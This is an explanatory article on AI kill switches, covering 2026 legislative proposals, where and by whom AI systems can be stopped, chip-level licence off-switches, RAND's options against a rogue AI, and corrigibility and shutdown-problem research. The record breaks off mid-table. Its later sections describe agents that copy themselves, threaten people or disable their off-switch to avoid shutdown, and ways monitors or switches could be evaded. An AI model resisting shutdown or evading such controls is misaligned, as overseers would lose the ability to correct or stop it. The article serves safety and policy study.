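# AI kill switches and shutdown research: the institutions needed to support and regulate them

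## What an AI kill switch is and why governments are considering one

An AI kill switch is a prepared means of quickly stopping or restricting an artificial intelligence system that has become dangerous. The idea comes from older machinery, such as the equipment in refineries and chemical plants that halts a process when hazardous conditions arise. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, begins its description of the AI version with that equipment. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) had earlier pointed to similar safeguards in nuclear reactors, financial markets and lifts. In all of these, the switch interrupts a failure after it has begun but before it can become a catastrophe.

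In 2026 "AI kill switch" became shorthand for a group of American legislative proposals. One of them, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. As Anadolu Agency pointed out in *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company's own staff would carry out the order on the company's own servers, so no literal button is involved. The bill and the others in the group were still proposals in late November 2026.

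Unlike a factory press, an AI model does not have a single location or a single power supply. Much of the difficulty with AI kill switches comes from how developers make and run these models.

### How developers make, store and run a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how companies build one. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. During pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other data, and an algorithm, rather than a programmer, adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of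 specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training an AI model produces, in practical terms, a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of that file and enough computers can run the model, which is called inference. When a user's request reaches a data centre, chips loaded with the weights compute a response and send it back. The same weights can serve many users at once, from many machines in several places. "The model" may therefore mean one file, a dozen copies of it, or thousands of simultaneous runs, and anyone ordering a shutdown has to specify which.

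Developers offer models to the public in two ways. Some keep the weights and let customers send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Every request passes through machines that the developer controls or rents, so the developer can refuse it. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after that. O'Brien and colleagues therefore limit their proposals to models behind an interface, because they consider such restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open-weight models. Companies also run models internally for their own research, where there may be no outside customer to cut off.

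Most of the recent alarm concerns AI agents. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a memory or the ability to run code, and to software that lets it plan and act over many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates agents as a heightened risk because they act autonomously, which makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm. Agents are also harder to stop than chatbots, because an agent may already have started a program on somebody else's server that will keep running after the model behind the agent has stopped.

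### What "shutdown" can mean

People use "shut it down" for at least six different acts, and they differ a good deal in what they leave running.

| Action | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting a user | Requests from one account, group or pattern of use | Service to everyone else |
| Throttling | Part of the volume, through a cap on requests or computing power | The same abilities, at a slower rate |
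| Disabling a capability | One function, such as browsing the web or running code | All other functions |
| Stopping inference | All computation of new outputs on the machines concerned | The stored weights, and programs that an agent has already started elsewhere |
| Stopping training | Further changes to the weights | Earlier versions already in service |
| Deleting weights | The developer's ability to run that model again | Copies in anyone else's hands |

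O'Brien and colleagues, then at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called measures of this kind "deployment corrections" and treated them as a set of tools to choose from. In one of their invented scenarios, a company finds that agents built on its model are running a destabilisation campaign against a small country and stealing trade secrets. Instead of switching the model off, the company caps the number of requests per hour for everyone except pre-approved customers, such as emergency services, and lifts the cap months later. The phrase "deployment corrections" has since appeared in the House bill, which asks the government to consider a graduated response: throttling, disabling a capability, suspension, shutdown, or a move to a backup or an earlier version.

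Some of these acts sound similar but have different effects. Ending public access does not stop inference if the company's own staff and agents keep using the model, which may be why the House bill lists the two separately. The bill also lists "stop inference" and "shut down" as separate actions without defining the second, so the officials who write the detailed rules would presumably have to decide how they differ. The bill concerns models in service and does not list stopping a training run, which is the power a developer would want if it were worried about what a half-trained model might become.

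People are most likely to confuse stopping a model with destroying it. Suppose a company runs agents from three data centres, discovers that they are copying customers' passwords, and stops inference everywhere. The agents take no further steps, but the weights remain in storage unchanged. An engineer can later load them on an isolated machine to investigate the fault. The company could also put the same model back into service without fixing it. If it had deleted every copy instead, it could do neither, and replacing the model would mean training again. If a thief had already taken a copy, deletion would destroy the company's evidence and leave the thief's copy working. The House bill would require a company under an order to preserve the weights and the telemetry, meaning the system's operating records.

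Companies have withdrawn AI models before. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay within 16 hours over toxic output, and that Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because it made things up. Both were easy to withdraw because hardly anyone depended on them. The researchers worry that companies will become less willing to pull a model once many other products run on it.

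### The four parts of a shutdown capability

A company able to perform all six acts could still fail in an emergency if nobody knew when to act or had the authority to decide. A working shutdown capability needs technical means, a trigger, an authority and a way to verify the result. All four need research, and they raise rather different questions.

The means are the tested controls that carry out the stop. The Indian Express (2026) observed that AI services run across many data centres with backup systems that save workloads during an outage, so equipment meant to keep a service running may also keep a dangerous one running. The newspaper also reported a suggestion to build switches into the chips themselves, which could take years. Researchers would have to establish which controls work against which kinds of incident, and whether a capable agent would let people use them.

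A trigger combines evidence with a threshold. The House bill would allow an order after a "covered incident", such as unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, or sabotage of an instruction to shut down. Such thresholds are partly a measurement problem. O'Brien and colleagues note that a monitoring system must limit both false alarms and missed incidents, and that an advanced model might evade it. Definitions also differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves "loss of control" for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for that. The House bill applies nearly the same phrase to a system that pursues, outside structured testing, a goal its developer or operator did not intend. That definition would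 cover much smaller failures, including some that an engineer could quickly correct.

Someone must also have the authority to order a shutdown. The developer is the obvious candidate because it knows the system best and holds the controls. The case for giving a government some power as well is that developers have commercial reasons to avoid a shutdown. Shutting down a system can break applications built on it and drive customers to a competitor, and O'Brien and colleagues argue that a cautious company risks falling behind less cautious ones. They suggest countering these pressures with regulatory oversight, industry standards or financial incentives, which stops short of letting a government order a shutdown. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considers it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.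 Those questions call for legal and institutional work rather than better engineering.

Verification involves checking before any emergency that the switch works, and checking after a shutdown order that the model has stopped. The House bill provides for the second check. The company confirms that it has complied, and officials then verify this through audits, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review. Governor Gavin Newsom of California addressed the first check in an executive order in September 2026. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reports that the order calls for recommendations on a switch whose efficacy would be confirmed on an ongoing basis by an independent verification organisation, an outside body that tests AI systems and developers' safety claims. Neither check is simple, because people can copy AI models. Charlotte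 Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro, for *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, that after an AI attack on infrastructure "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down".

An official responding to an incident has to decide quickly how to stop it. Feldgoise and colleagues reduce the task to a few questions: where the incident originates, which is the least disruptive mechanism that would halt it, who owns that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. Blocking an internet address may be enough to stop a criminal who misuses a commercial model, but an agent that has escaped its test environment without the company's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, each controlled by a different owner.

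### How the idea reached legislatures

The term "kill switch" made headlines in 2024 because of a voluntary agreement that did not include one. At a summit in Seoul that May, 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Zhipu, agreed to a text archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and explain what it would do if a model reached one. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all.

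In the Fortune article *Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'*, Sloan (2024) described this as a "so-called kill switch" and noted that the agreement had no legal weight and defined no specific thresholds. Measured against the four parts, the Seoul text let each company write its own trigger, with outside input, and decide when it applied. It offered some public transparency as verification, but did not require any technical means of stopping a model already running.

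That same year, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly, as CBS News reported in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The requirement would have covered only models that companies directly control. Newsom vetoed the bill, warning that it could stifle innovation and that the smaller models it exempted could also be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible 'kill switch'* (2026).

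The politics changed in the summer of 2026, when developers disclosed a series of incidents with AI agents, including a July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by agents built on OpenAI models. On 23 July, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress, and other federal bills on controlling or stopping AI systems followed in September. On 18 September Newsom, who had vetoed the earlier requirement, signed the order to study a new one. The order did not require a switch. The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026) gives 16 November as the deadline for a report on feasibility. Newsom presented the order as a response to federal inaction, the same week that President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax.

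The proposals immediately met practical objections. The Indian Express wrote that most experts consider AI kill switches impractical. It cited no survey for this, but its reasons are more persuasive. Abruptly stopping AI systems could disrupt the power grids and financial networks tied to them, and hackers could take control of a software switch. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio similarly told ITPro that businesses' workflows could fail overnight. These objections apply most strongly to a single, total off-switch and less to capping requests or suspending one tool, which is presumably why the House bill includes gentler steps.

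California's report came out on the day of the deadline. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, it recommends that state officials be able to halt a model immediately when strong evidence shows that a catastrophe is close or that people may well lose control of the system. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would remove the danger. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system themselves, and that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. The recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts on them. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom's administration had drafted the legislation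 by 26 November and that Newsom wanted lawmakers to pass it before he left office.

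## Where an AI system can be stopped, and by whom

A request to a hosted AI model passes through a customer's account, often through agent software, and then over a network to a server, which may be in a data centre that belongs to someone else. People can interrupt the system at any of these intervention points. In their Georgetown explainer, Feldgoise and colleagues call whoever has technical control at such a point its "intervention owner", and note that this may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. An official with legal power to order a shutdown may therefore need several other organisations to carry it out.

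Feldgoise and colleagues also distinguish surgical interventions from blunt ones, and both kinds exist at every level. A network operator can temporarily block one internet address or cut the connections between many of them. Someone with access to the hardware can disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre. A blunt measure is more likely to contain an incident of unknown extent, but it also does more damage to bystanders. The table applies the distinction to seven intervention points.

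| Intervention point | Who usually holds the control | Surgical action | Blunt action |
|---|---|---|---|
| User account and interface | The developer, or a company that resells access | Block one request or account | Close the interface to everyone |
| Agent software and credentials | The business running the agent, and the services it logs in to | End one session or revoke one password | Disable every agent in the business |
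| Model server | The developer, or whoever hosts the model | Stop one running copy | Stop inference on every server |
| Cloud provider | The company renting out the machines | Suspend one customer | Suspend every customer running the model |
| Network | Internet providers and the operators of routing and naming systems | Block one address | Disconnect whole networks |
| Data centre and power | The facility's operator and its electricity supplier | Disconnect one chip or rack | Cut power to the building |
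| Chip | Whoever has the machine, or a licensing authority under some proposals | Slow or disable one chip | Refuse licences to all chips |

### Accounts, agents and model servers

A developer can act fastest by blocking a customer's account, which should take seconds and leave other customers undisturbed. Deciding to block it can take much longer. OpenAI revised its procedure after the Hugging Face breach. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an automated monitor alerts staff to a dangerous-looking agent, and they have to pause it unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Account controls fail when a blocked customer returns under another name or moves to a different company's model.

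The second place to intervene is the agent, which acts through a harness, the software that turns the model's outputs into actions, and needs credentials such as passwords and digital keys to get into other systems. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that works on both the harness and the credentials. According to Axios, an operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent would need. Revoking credentials does not depend on the agent's cooperation, because the system it is trying to enter refuses it access. MuleSoft claims that the order to stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product. Revocation would not help much against an agent that had stolen credentials nobody knew about, and it also stops any ordinary programs that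 share the revoked credentials.

Many businesses have no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. ITPro cites a survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals lacked one, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. Kiteworks has a commercial interest in the subject, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

Stopping inference on the model's servers halts every agent that depends on them, whichever customer started it, but also cuts off every legitimate user. The operator needs an accurate list of where the model is running. The developer's own controls cannot reach a copy running on a machine that the developer doesn't know about.

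### Cloud providers, networks and power

Many developers and their customers rent computers from cloud providers, who can stop an AI system by suspending the customer's account. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the literature on 20 mechanisms for governing AI through computing hardware and grades how ready each one is. It places suspending a cloud customer in the top category, "currently deployable", because providers already suspend accounts and restrict access to chips in their ordinary business. A provider can do this quickly, but it also stops everything else the customer runs on that account. The customer can move to a provider in a less regulated country, and suspension does not affect computers that people own themselves.

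Providers may also struggle to tell which customer to suspend. They can see how many chips a customer uses, for how long and with how much network traffic. Classifiers using such signals have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, though Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. A larger problem for emergency shutdown is that most hardware-level mechanisms are designed to monitor training, while a model that is already doing harm is usually running inference. Ansari finds no comprehensive framework for governing the computing power used for inference. A provider would probably depend on a tip from the developer or a government.

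Network operators can isolate a system without access to the machine it runs on. Blocking one address is quick and fairly cheap, but it may also cut off unrelated services that share the address. The block does not stop computation, so an agent behind it can keep working with whatever it already has, and it may find another route around the block.

An operator can stop the computation by cutting the power to a data centre and disconnecting its batteries and backup generators. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rates data-centre controls as highly ready, meaning that no technological hurdle stands in the way. However, every other customer in the building also loses service. The right building can also be hard to find. An electricity meter can show a large computing load,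 but, as Ansari notes, its readings alone are not enough to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

### Chips that stop when a licence expires

All of these measures require someone to know where the machine is, and some of the relevant machines are hidden. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) traced Nvidia chips that reach China despite American export controls, some through universities or transshipment in Southeast Asia. A control built into the chip would stay with it wherever it was shipped.

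Researchers have been proposing controls built into AI chips for several years. PC Gamer's *AI kill switches have been proposed by several academic institutions* describes a paper by researchers at Cambridge, OpenAI and other institutions. In their proposal, a co-processor on the chip checks a digital certificate and slows or disables the hardware if the certificate has expired. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that need a similar "operating license". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares the licence to a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computation. Once the chip has used that amount, it stops or slows down until its operator obtains another licence.

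The owner of a chip controls what information reaches it and can block a "stop" message. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) therefore calls an expiring licence the only reliable form of remote off-switch. An owner who blocks all communication also blocks the licence's renewal, so the chip stops when the licence expires.

The most detailed design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Thousands of small "security blocks" would sit across each chip, and each would control some simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as routing packets of data. A block goes through the same cycle again and again:

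1. It generates a random number that it will use only once, and the chip passes this number to the authority that issues licences.
2. The authority signs a licence for that particular number with a secret key.
3. The block checks the signature and, if it is genuine, adds to a stored usage allowance.
4. Every authorised operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

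The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence, and the signature makes a licence hard to forge. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) identifies forgery as a key risk for schemes of this kind. Because the blocks are independent, an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits next to them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip like Nvidia's H100.

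The design is less suited to a sudden emergency. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that a broken connection can be repaired before it shuts down legitimate users. But a dangerous system could also keep running for days after the authority refused to renew its licence. Shorter licences would stop it sooner but would make accidental shutdowns more common.

Off-switches built into AI chips are years from use. Ansari places them and remote disablement in the category "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Published estimates are 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. Nvidia's H100 already provides some of the groundwork, since it has a built-in cryptographic identity and checks that its firmware is genuine. However, Nvidia designed those features for customers sharing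 a cloud, not to resist an owner who attacks the chip physically.

An authority might also slow a chip down without stopping it. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) object that a full shutdown also stops a chip from doing harmless work and creates a single point of failure. They and their colleagues at Princeton simulated an Nvidia A100 chip and restricted parts of its memory system while it ran calculations typical of a language model. Reducing a memory resource to an eighth of its normal level cut performance by up to 80%, and the simulated chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a thousandth of a second. Slowing the shared cache hurt performance when the model was producing its answer, while shrinking that cache hurt performance when the model was reading the prompt.

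Slowing an agent to a fifth of its usual speed would give investigators time, but the agent could still steal a password. The results come entirely from simulation and rest on the assumptions that another system has detected the danger and that the attacker cannot alter the chip.

### The security objection to remote chip controls

A mechanism that can disable every advanced AI chip is an attractive target. Petrie acknowledges two obvious attacks on the authority's secret keys. A thief could issue unlimited licences and make the switch useless, while an attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys would disable the chips permanently. He recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to cooperate to sign. These precautions would help with stolen keys, but Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the more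 serious threat from a hostile state, because a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture would be in every chip in a production run.

The same power worries people who expect its lawful holder to misuse it. *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* (Castro, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, argued that the technology would raise costs for American chipmakers and make users at home and abroad fear that the US government could shut down their computing unilaterally. Ansari thinks the political objection to remote disablement is harder to overcome than the engineering problems, because few countries would accept another state's control over their computers.

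Dividing the authority among several governments is the usual answer, but its effect depends on how many of them must approve each licence. If ten governments must all approve, any one of them can switch off the chips by refusing, which defeats the purpose of dividing the authority. If approval from any one of the ten is enough, the chips stop only when all ten refuse. That protects users from a single hostile government, but it also lets a single reckless one keep a dangerous system running.

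This dispute has extended to a milder measure, the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 to address smuggling. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the bill would require security mechanisms in advanced chips before export, possibly including periodic location checks. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that it does not specify how manufacturers should track the chips. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, answers critics that location checks create neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. That is true of software that only reports a chip's location. But region locking, a proposal Ansari also reviews, would disable a chip whose location nobody can confirm, so the critics have reason to think that location checks could make it easier to disable chips later.

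### Three cases

**A customer misuses a hosted model.** Suppose a criminal uses a commercial model to write malicious software. The developer can block the account and the harness, and filter the internet address if the criminal opens new accounts from the same place. The model would keep running for everyone else. Feldgoise and colleagues also list disconnecting chips as a possible measure, but that would usually be excessive in a case like this. The developer cannot control malicious software the criminal has already downloaded, so the people whose machines it attacks have to deal with it separately.

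**An agent runs on outside servers without its developer's knowledge.** Who can stop the agent depends mainly on where its model is running. The agent may have rented a server and started programs there while its model still runs on the developer's machines. The developer can then stop inference so that the agent can no longer plan, but the programs will continue until the cloud provider removes them. If the agent has instead copied its weights to the outside server, switching off the developer's machines will not stop it.

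In that second situation, the cloud provider is mainly responsible for intervening. It can suspend the account, and network operators can isolate the server in the meantime. If copies of the agent are running with several providers, those providers would need to act almost simultaneously, because any surviving copy could start more. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, warns that a developer who notices a problem in another company's system could need hours or days just to reach the right people and persuade them. Governments have a similar problem at an earlier stage, because they need to work out who is behind an attack before they can shape an international response. This emerged as a key need in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants played senior American officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue agents.

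**Anyone can download the weights.** Suppose a developer publishes a model and learns a month later that it gives competent help with building a weapon. The developer can remove the file from its website and stop hosting the model, but every existing copy still works, and there is no common account to block. Cloud providers can refuse to run it, which would matter for the largest open models because they need expensive servers. Smaller ones run on personal computers, and Barnett and colleagues give monitoring or restricting consumer computing their lowest readiness rating. The model is also hard to recognise because users can modify it and, as Ansari notes, strip out or forge the records of where it came from.

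Licensed chips would not help in this case any time soon, because the computers already in people's homes lack the necessary circuits. Developers could in theory publish models that run only on particular hardware, or that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes, but Barnett and colleagues rate both ideas as lacking even functional prototypes. They rate limits on releasing dangerous models as highly ready, so the only dependable point of control is the decision whether to publish. According to PC Gamer, a House of Lords committee has already raised this difficulty with executives from Microsoft and Meta, who avoided the question of whether they could recall an unsafe model.

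### RAND's study of global options

A dangerous AI that had copied itself to computers around the world would combine the worst features of the last two cases. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asked what the United States could do about such an AI if it posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. The study, for the American research organisation RAND, is a preliminary analysis and involved no experiments. Vermeer chose three options that could have worldwide reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. For each, he reviewed the evidence on its effects and set out what would have to be true for it to work.

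The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. One explosion would produce a field stronger than three quarters of its maximum over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, the result is highly uncertain. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and large computing facilities may be among the better shielded buildings. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. If the AI survived, people would have severely damaged the electricity and communications systems they needed to fight it.

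Vermeer next considered shutting down the internet. This could prevent an AI from spreading and coordinating its copies, but it would not remove the copies, and people would have to do that without the internet themselves. He examined three ways to do it:

- Backbone companies could withdraw the routing information that tells networks how to reach one another. The United States would need control of nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad.
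- Operators could shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 operators have their headquarters in the United States, which makes this more tractable. However, other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and a capable AI could use numerical addresses directly.
- Crews could physically disconnect exchange points and undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private and satellite links would remain.

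All three would harm payments, public safety and industrial control systems, among much else.

The last option is to use other software against the AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would multiply and use up the computing power that the AI needs, and "hunter/killer" systems, which would find its copies and erase them. A hunter could have whole data centres to run on while the rogue AI had to find machines wherever it could. But a hunter independent enough to win might also escape human control, and restrictions strong enough to prevent that might make it lose. Vermeer considers this option highly speculative, but relatively more likely to work than the other two.

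Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not be effective against an AI that has already spread worldwide, even if governments accept severe collateral damage, and that preventing such a situation therefore matters most. His selection criteria affect this result, because he deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. He expects these to work better wherever the authorities can identify specific targets. He also argues that governments could respond with rapid local, regional and national action if they had arranged it with their partners before the crisis began.

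## Whether an AI system will accept being shut down

Suspending an agent's cloud account or cutting the power to its data centre does not require the agent's cooperation. But a capable agent that expects a shutdown may act first. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, suggests that it might copy itself to new servers, make threats or disable its own off-switch. Since at least 2015, researchers have therefore also worked on how to build a system that would not try to prevent its own shutdown.

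### Why an agent might avoid shutdown

The usual argument that an AI system might resist being shut down begins with an agent that picks whichever action it expects to achieve its goal best. Almost any goal is easier to achieve while running than while switched off, so the agent has a reason to keep running even if it doesn't fear death and nobody gave it the aim of staying on. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Philosophers call staying on an "instrumentally convergent" goal because it would be useful to agents with very different final goals. Words such as "goal" and "prefer" are shorthand here for the agent acting as if it had goals and preferences, whatever is going on inside it.

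The argument does not apply to every program. Thornley contrasts the agents it covers with MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which has no information about being switched off and no way to prevent it, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. An agent that can browse the web, run code and write to its operators might learn of a planned shutdown and try to prevent it.

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the argument considers goals one at a time. An agent may have many goals, including respect for people's wishes, and staying on could help with one while damaging others. A catastrophe that wiped out humanity would also set back most goals, so an agent about to cause one might have good reason to stop. This weakens the claim that almost any capable agent would resist shutdown, but it is less reassuring about an agent whose training has gone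 wrong, the kind people would most want to switch off.

A similar dispute concerns agents in situations unlike any in their training. Krakovna and Kramar, in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), assume that training is equally likely to produce any set of rewards that fits the agent's training experience. If one such set makes shutting down the best choice in a new situation, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to produces another set that fits the training equally well. Under this new set, an agent that cares enough about the future will prefer to stay on. Each additional state of this kind gives another such set, so when there are many, the sets that favour shutdown are a small minority.

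Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these sets of rewards are equally likely. He argues that modern models learn general features of situations, so one that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. He seems right that the assumption describes current models poorly. But they may not have learned the right general rule about shutdown, and Thorstad accepts that including more shutdown requests in training could improve safety.

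### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the standard name for the disposition researchers want. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and it repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them. It also preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other agents. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) describe corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. Nayebi (2026) explains that part of the appeal of corrigibility is that designers would not have to specify everything humans value first.

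Soares and colleagues think that penalising an agent for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button is generally unsatisfactory, because the agent would still have a reason to search for some form of manipulation that the penalty doesn't cover. They would rather build an agent that never has such a reason.

They studied the problem in a very simple model. The programmers have one scoring rule for the agent's ordinary work, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards it for shutting down. Decision theorists call such a rule a utility function. The task is to combine the two so that the agent will:

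1. shut down when someone presses the button;
2. not try to prevent anyone from pressing it;
3. not press the button itself or cause others to press it;
4. build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too;
5. otherwise do its ordinary work as well as possible.

The reward for shutting down is difficult to set. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from its ordinary work. If shutting down earns only 2 points, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down earns 50, it gains by getting somebody to press the button, and it might do something harmful to make that happen. At exactly 10 points it has no reason to interfere either way, but the right number changes whenever the agent expects more or fewer points from its work.

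Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had proposed a way of adjusting the number automatically, known as utility indifference. When someone presses the button, the agent receives the score for shutting down plus a compensation:

compensation = (expected score from ordinary work if nobody presses) − (expected score from shutting down if somebody does)

The agent then expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it will not give up even a small part of that total to make a press more or less likely. It still shuts down on command, because by then the compensation is fixed and shutting down adds the most to its total.

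Soares and colleagues found that a version of this rule fails in two ways. For example, an agent writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines obey a shutdown command, because the compensation cancels whatever it would lose by leaving them uncontrollable. This violates the fourth requirement.

The other failure is that the agent may arrange its own shutdown after bad luck, because the rule makes it plan as though nobody will ever press the button. Suppose the agent will receive 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. But the agent can also build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, and the agent considers only those cases, so it values this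 plan at 10 points and builds the arm. An agent that cannot reach its button might instead commit to doing damage after any bad luck, so that people would press the button.

Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might solve the coin problem. They were less hopeful about the machinery problem, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. They concluded that no solution yet existed.

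### Interruptions while an agent is learning

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) addressed a narrower problem, in which an agent that learns by trial and error comes to avoid whatever gets it interrupted. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside before it receives any reward. If we ignore travel time, these interruptions lower the average reward for going outside from 1 to 0.5. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, although its owners consider the outdoor work more important.

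Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. They call an agent safely interruptible if the influence of past interruptions fades and it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. Early in training, the agent must sometimes carry on despite an interruption signal so that it can explore enough, but the chance that a signal succeeds rises towards certainty over time.

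Some learning methods are already safely interruptible, meaning that forced stops do not teach the agent to avoid being stopped. In Q-learning, the agent estimates an action's value by assuming that it will make the best available choice afterwards, so a forced stop does not distort the estimate. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so a forced stop can lower the estimated value of the action that led to it. Orseau and Armstrong show that a simple change to Sarsa solves this problem, and that even an idealised agent that learns to behave optimally in a very broad class of environments can be safely interruptible.

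These results assume that the designers have given the agent the correct reward, and the proof for Q-learning also requires the agent to try every action in every situation infinitely often. So the results help when an agent has the right goal but needs occasional correction while it learns. An emergency shutdown is more likely to involve an agent with the wrong goal.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed making the agent uncertain about its goal. In the game, a robot is trying to do what is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is. It has a plan whose value to the human is U, which may be positive or negative. The robot can carry out the plan without consulting the human, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

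Suppose first that the human judges perfectly. She allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields whichever is larger, U or 0. Before the robot knows U, it expects E[max(U, 0)] from waiting, where E means the average over everything it considers possible. Without the human, it has to choose between acting and switching off on its average estimate alone, which gives it max(E[U], 0). The gain from deferring to the human is therefore:

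gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This gain can never be negative. Since max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, its average must be at least as large as both E[U] and 0. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, the gain is strictly greater than zero, because the human's decision gives the robot information that it cannot get by acting alone.

Suppose the robot estimates a 95% chance that its plan is worth +10 and a 5% chance that it is worth −20. The table shows the expected value of each choice, including when the human makes the wrong decision 20% of the time.

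| Robot's choice | If the plan is good (95%) | If the plan is bad (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 8.5 |
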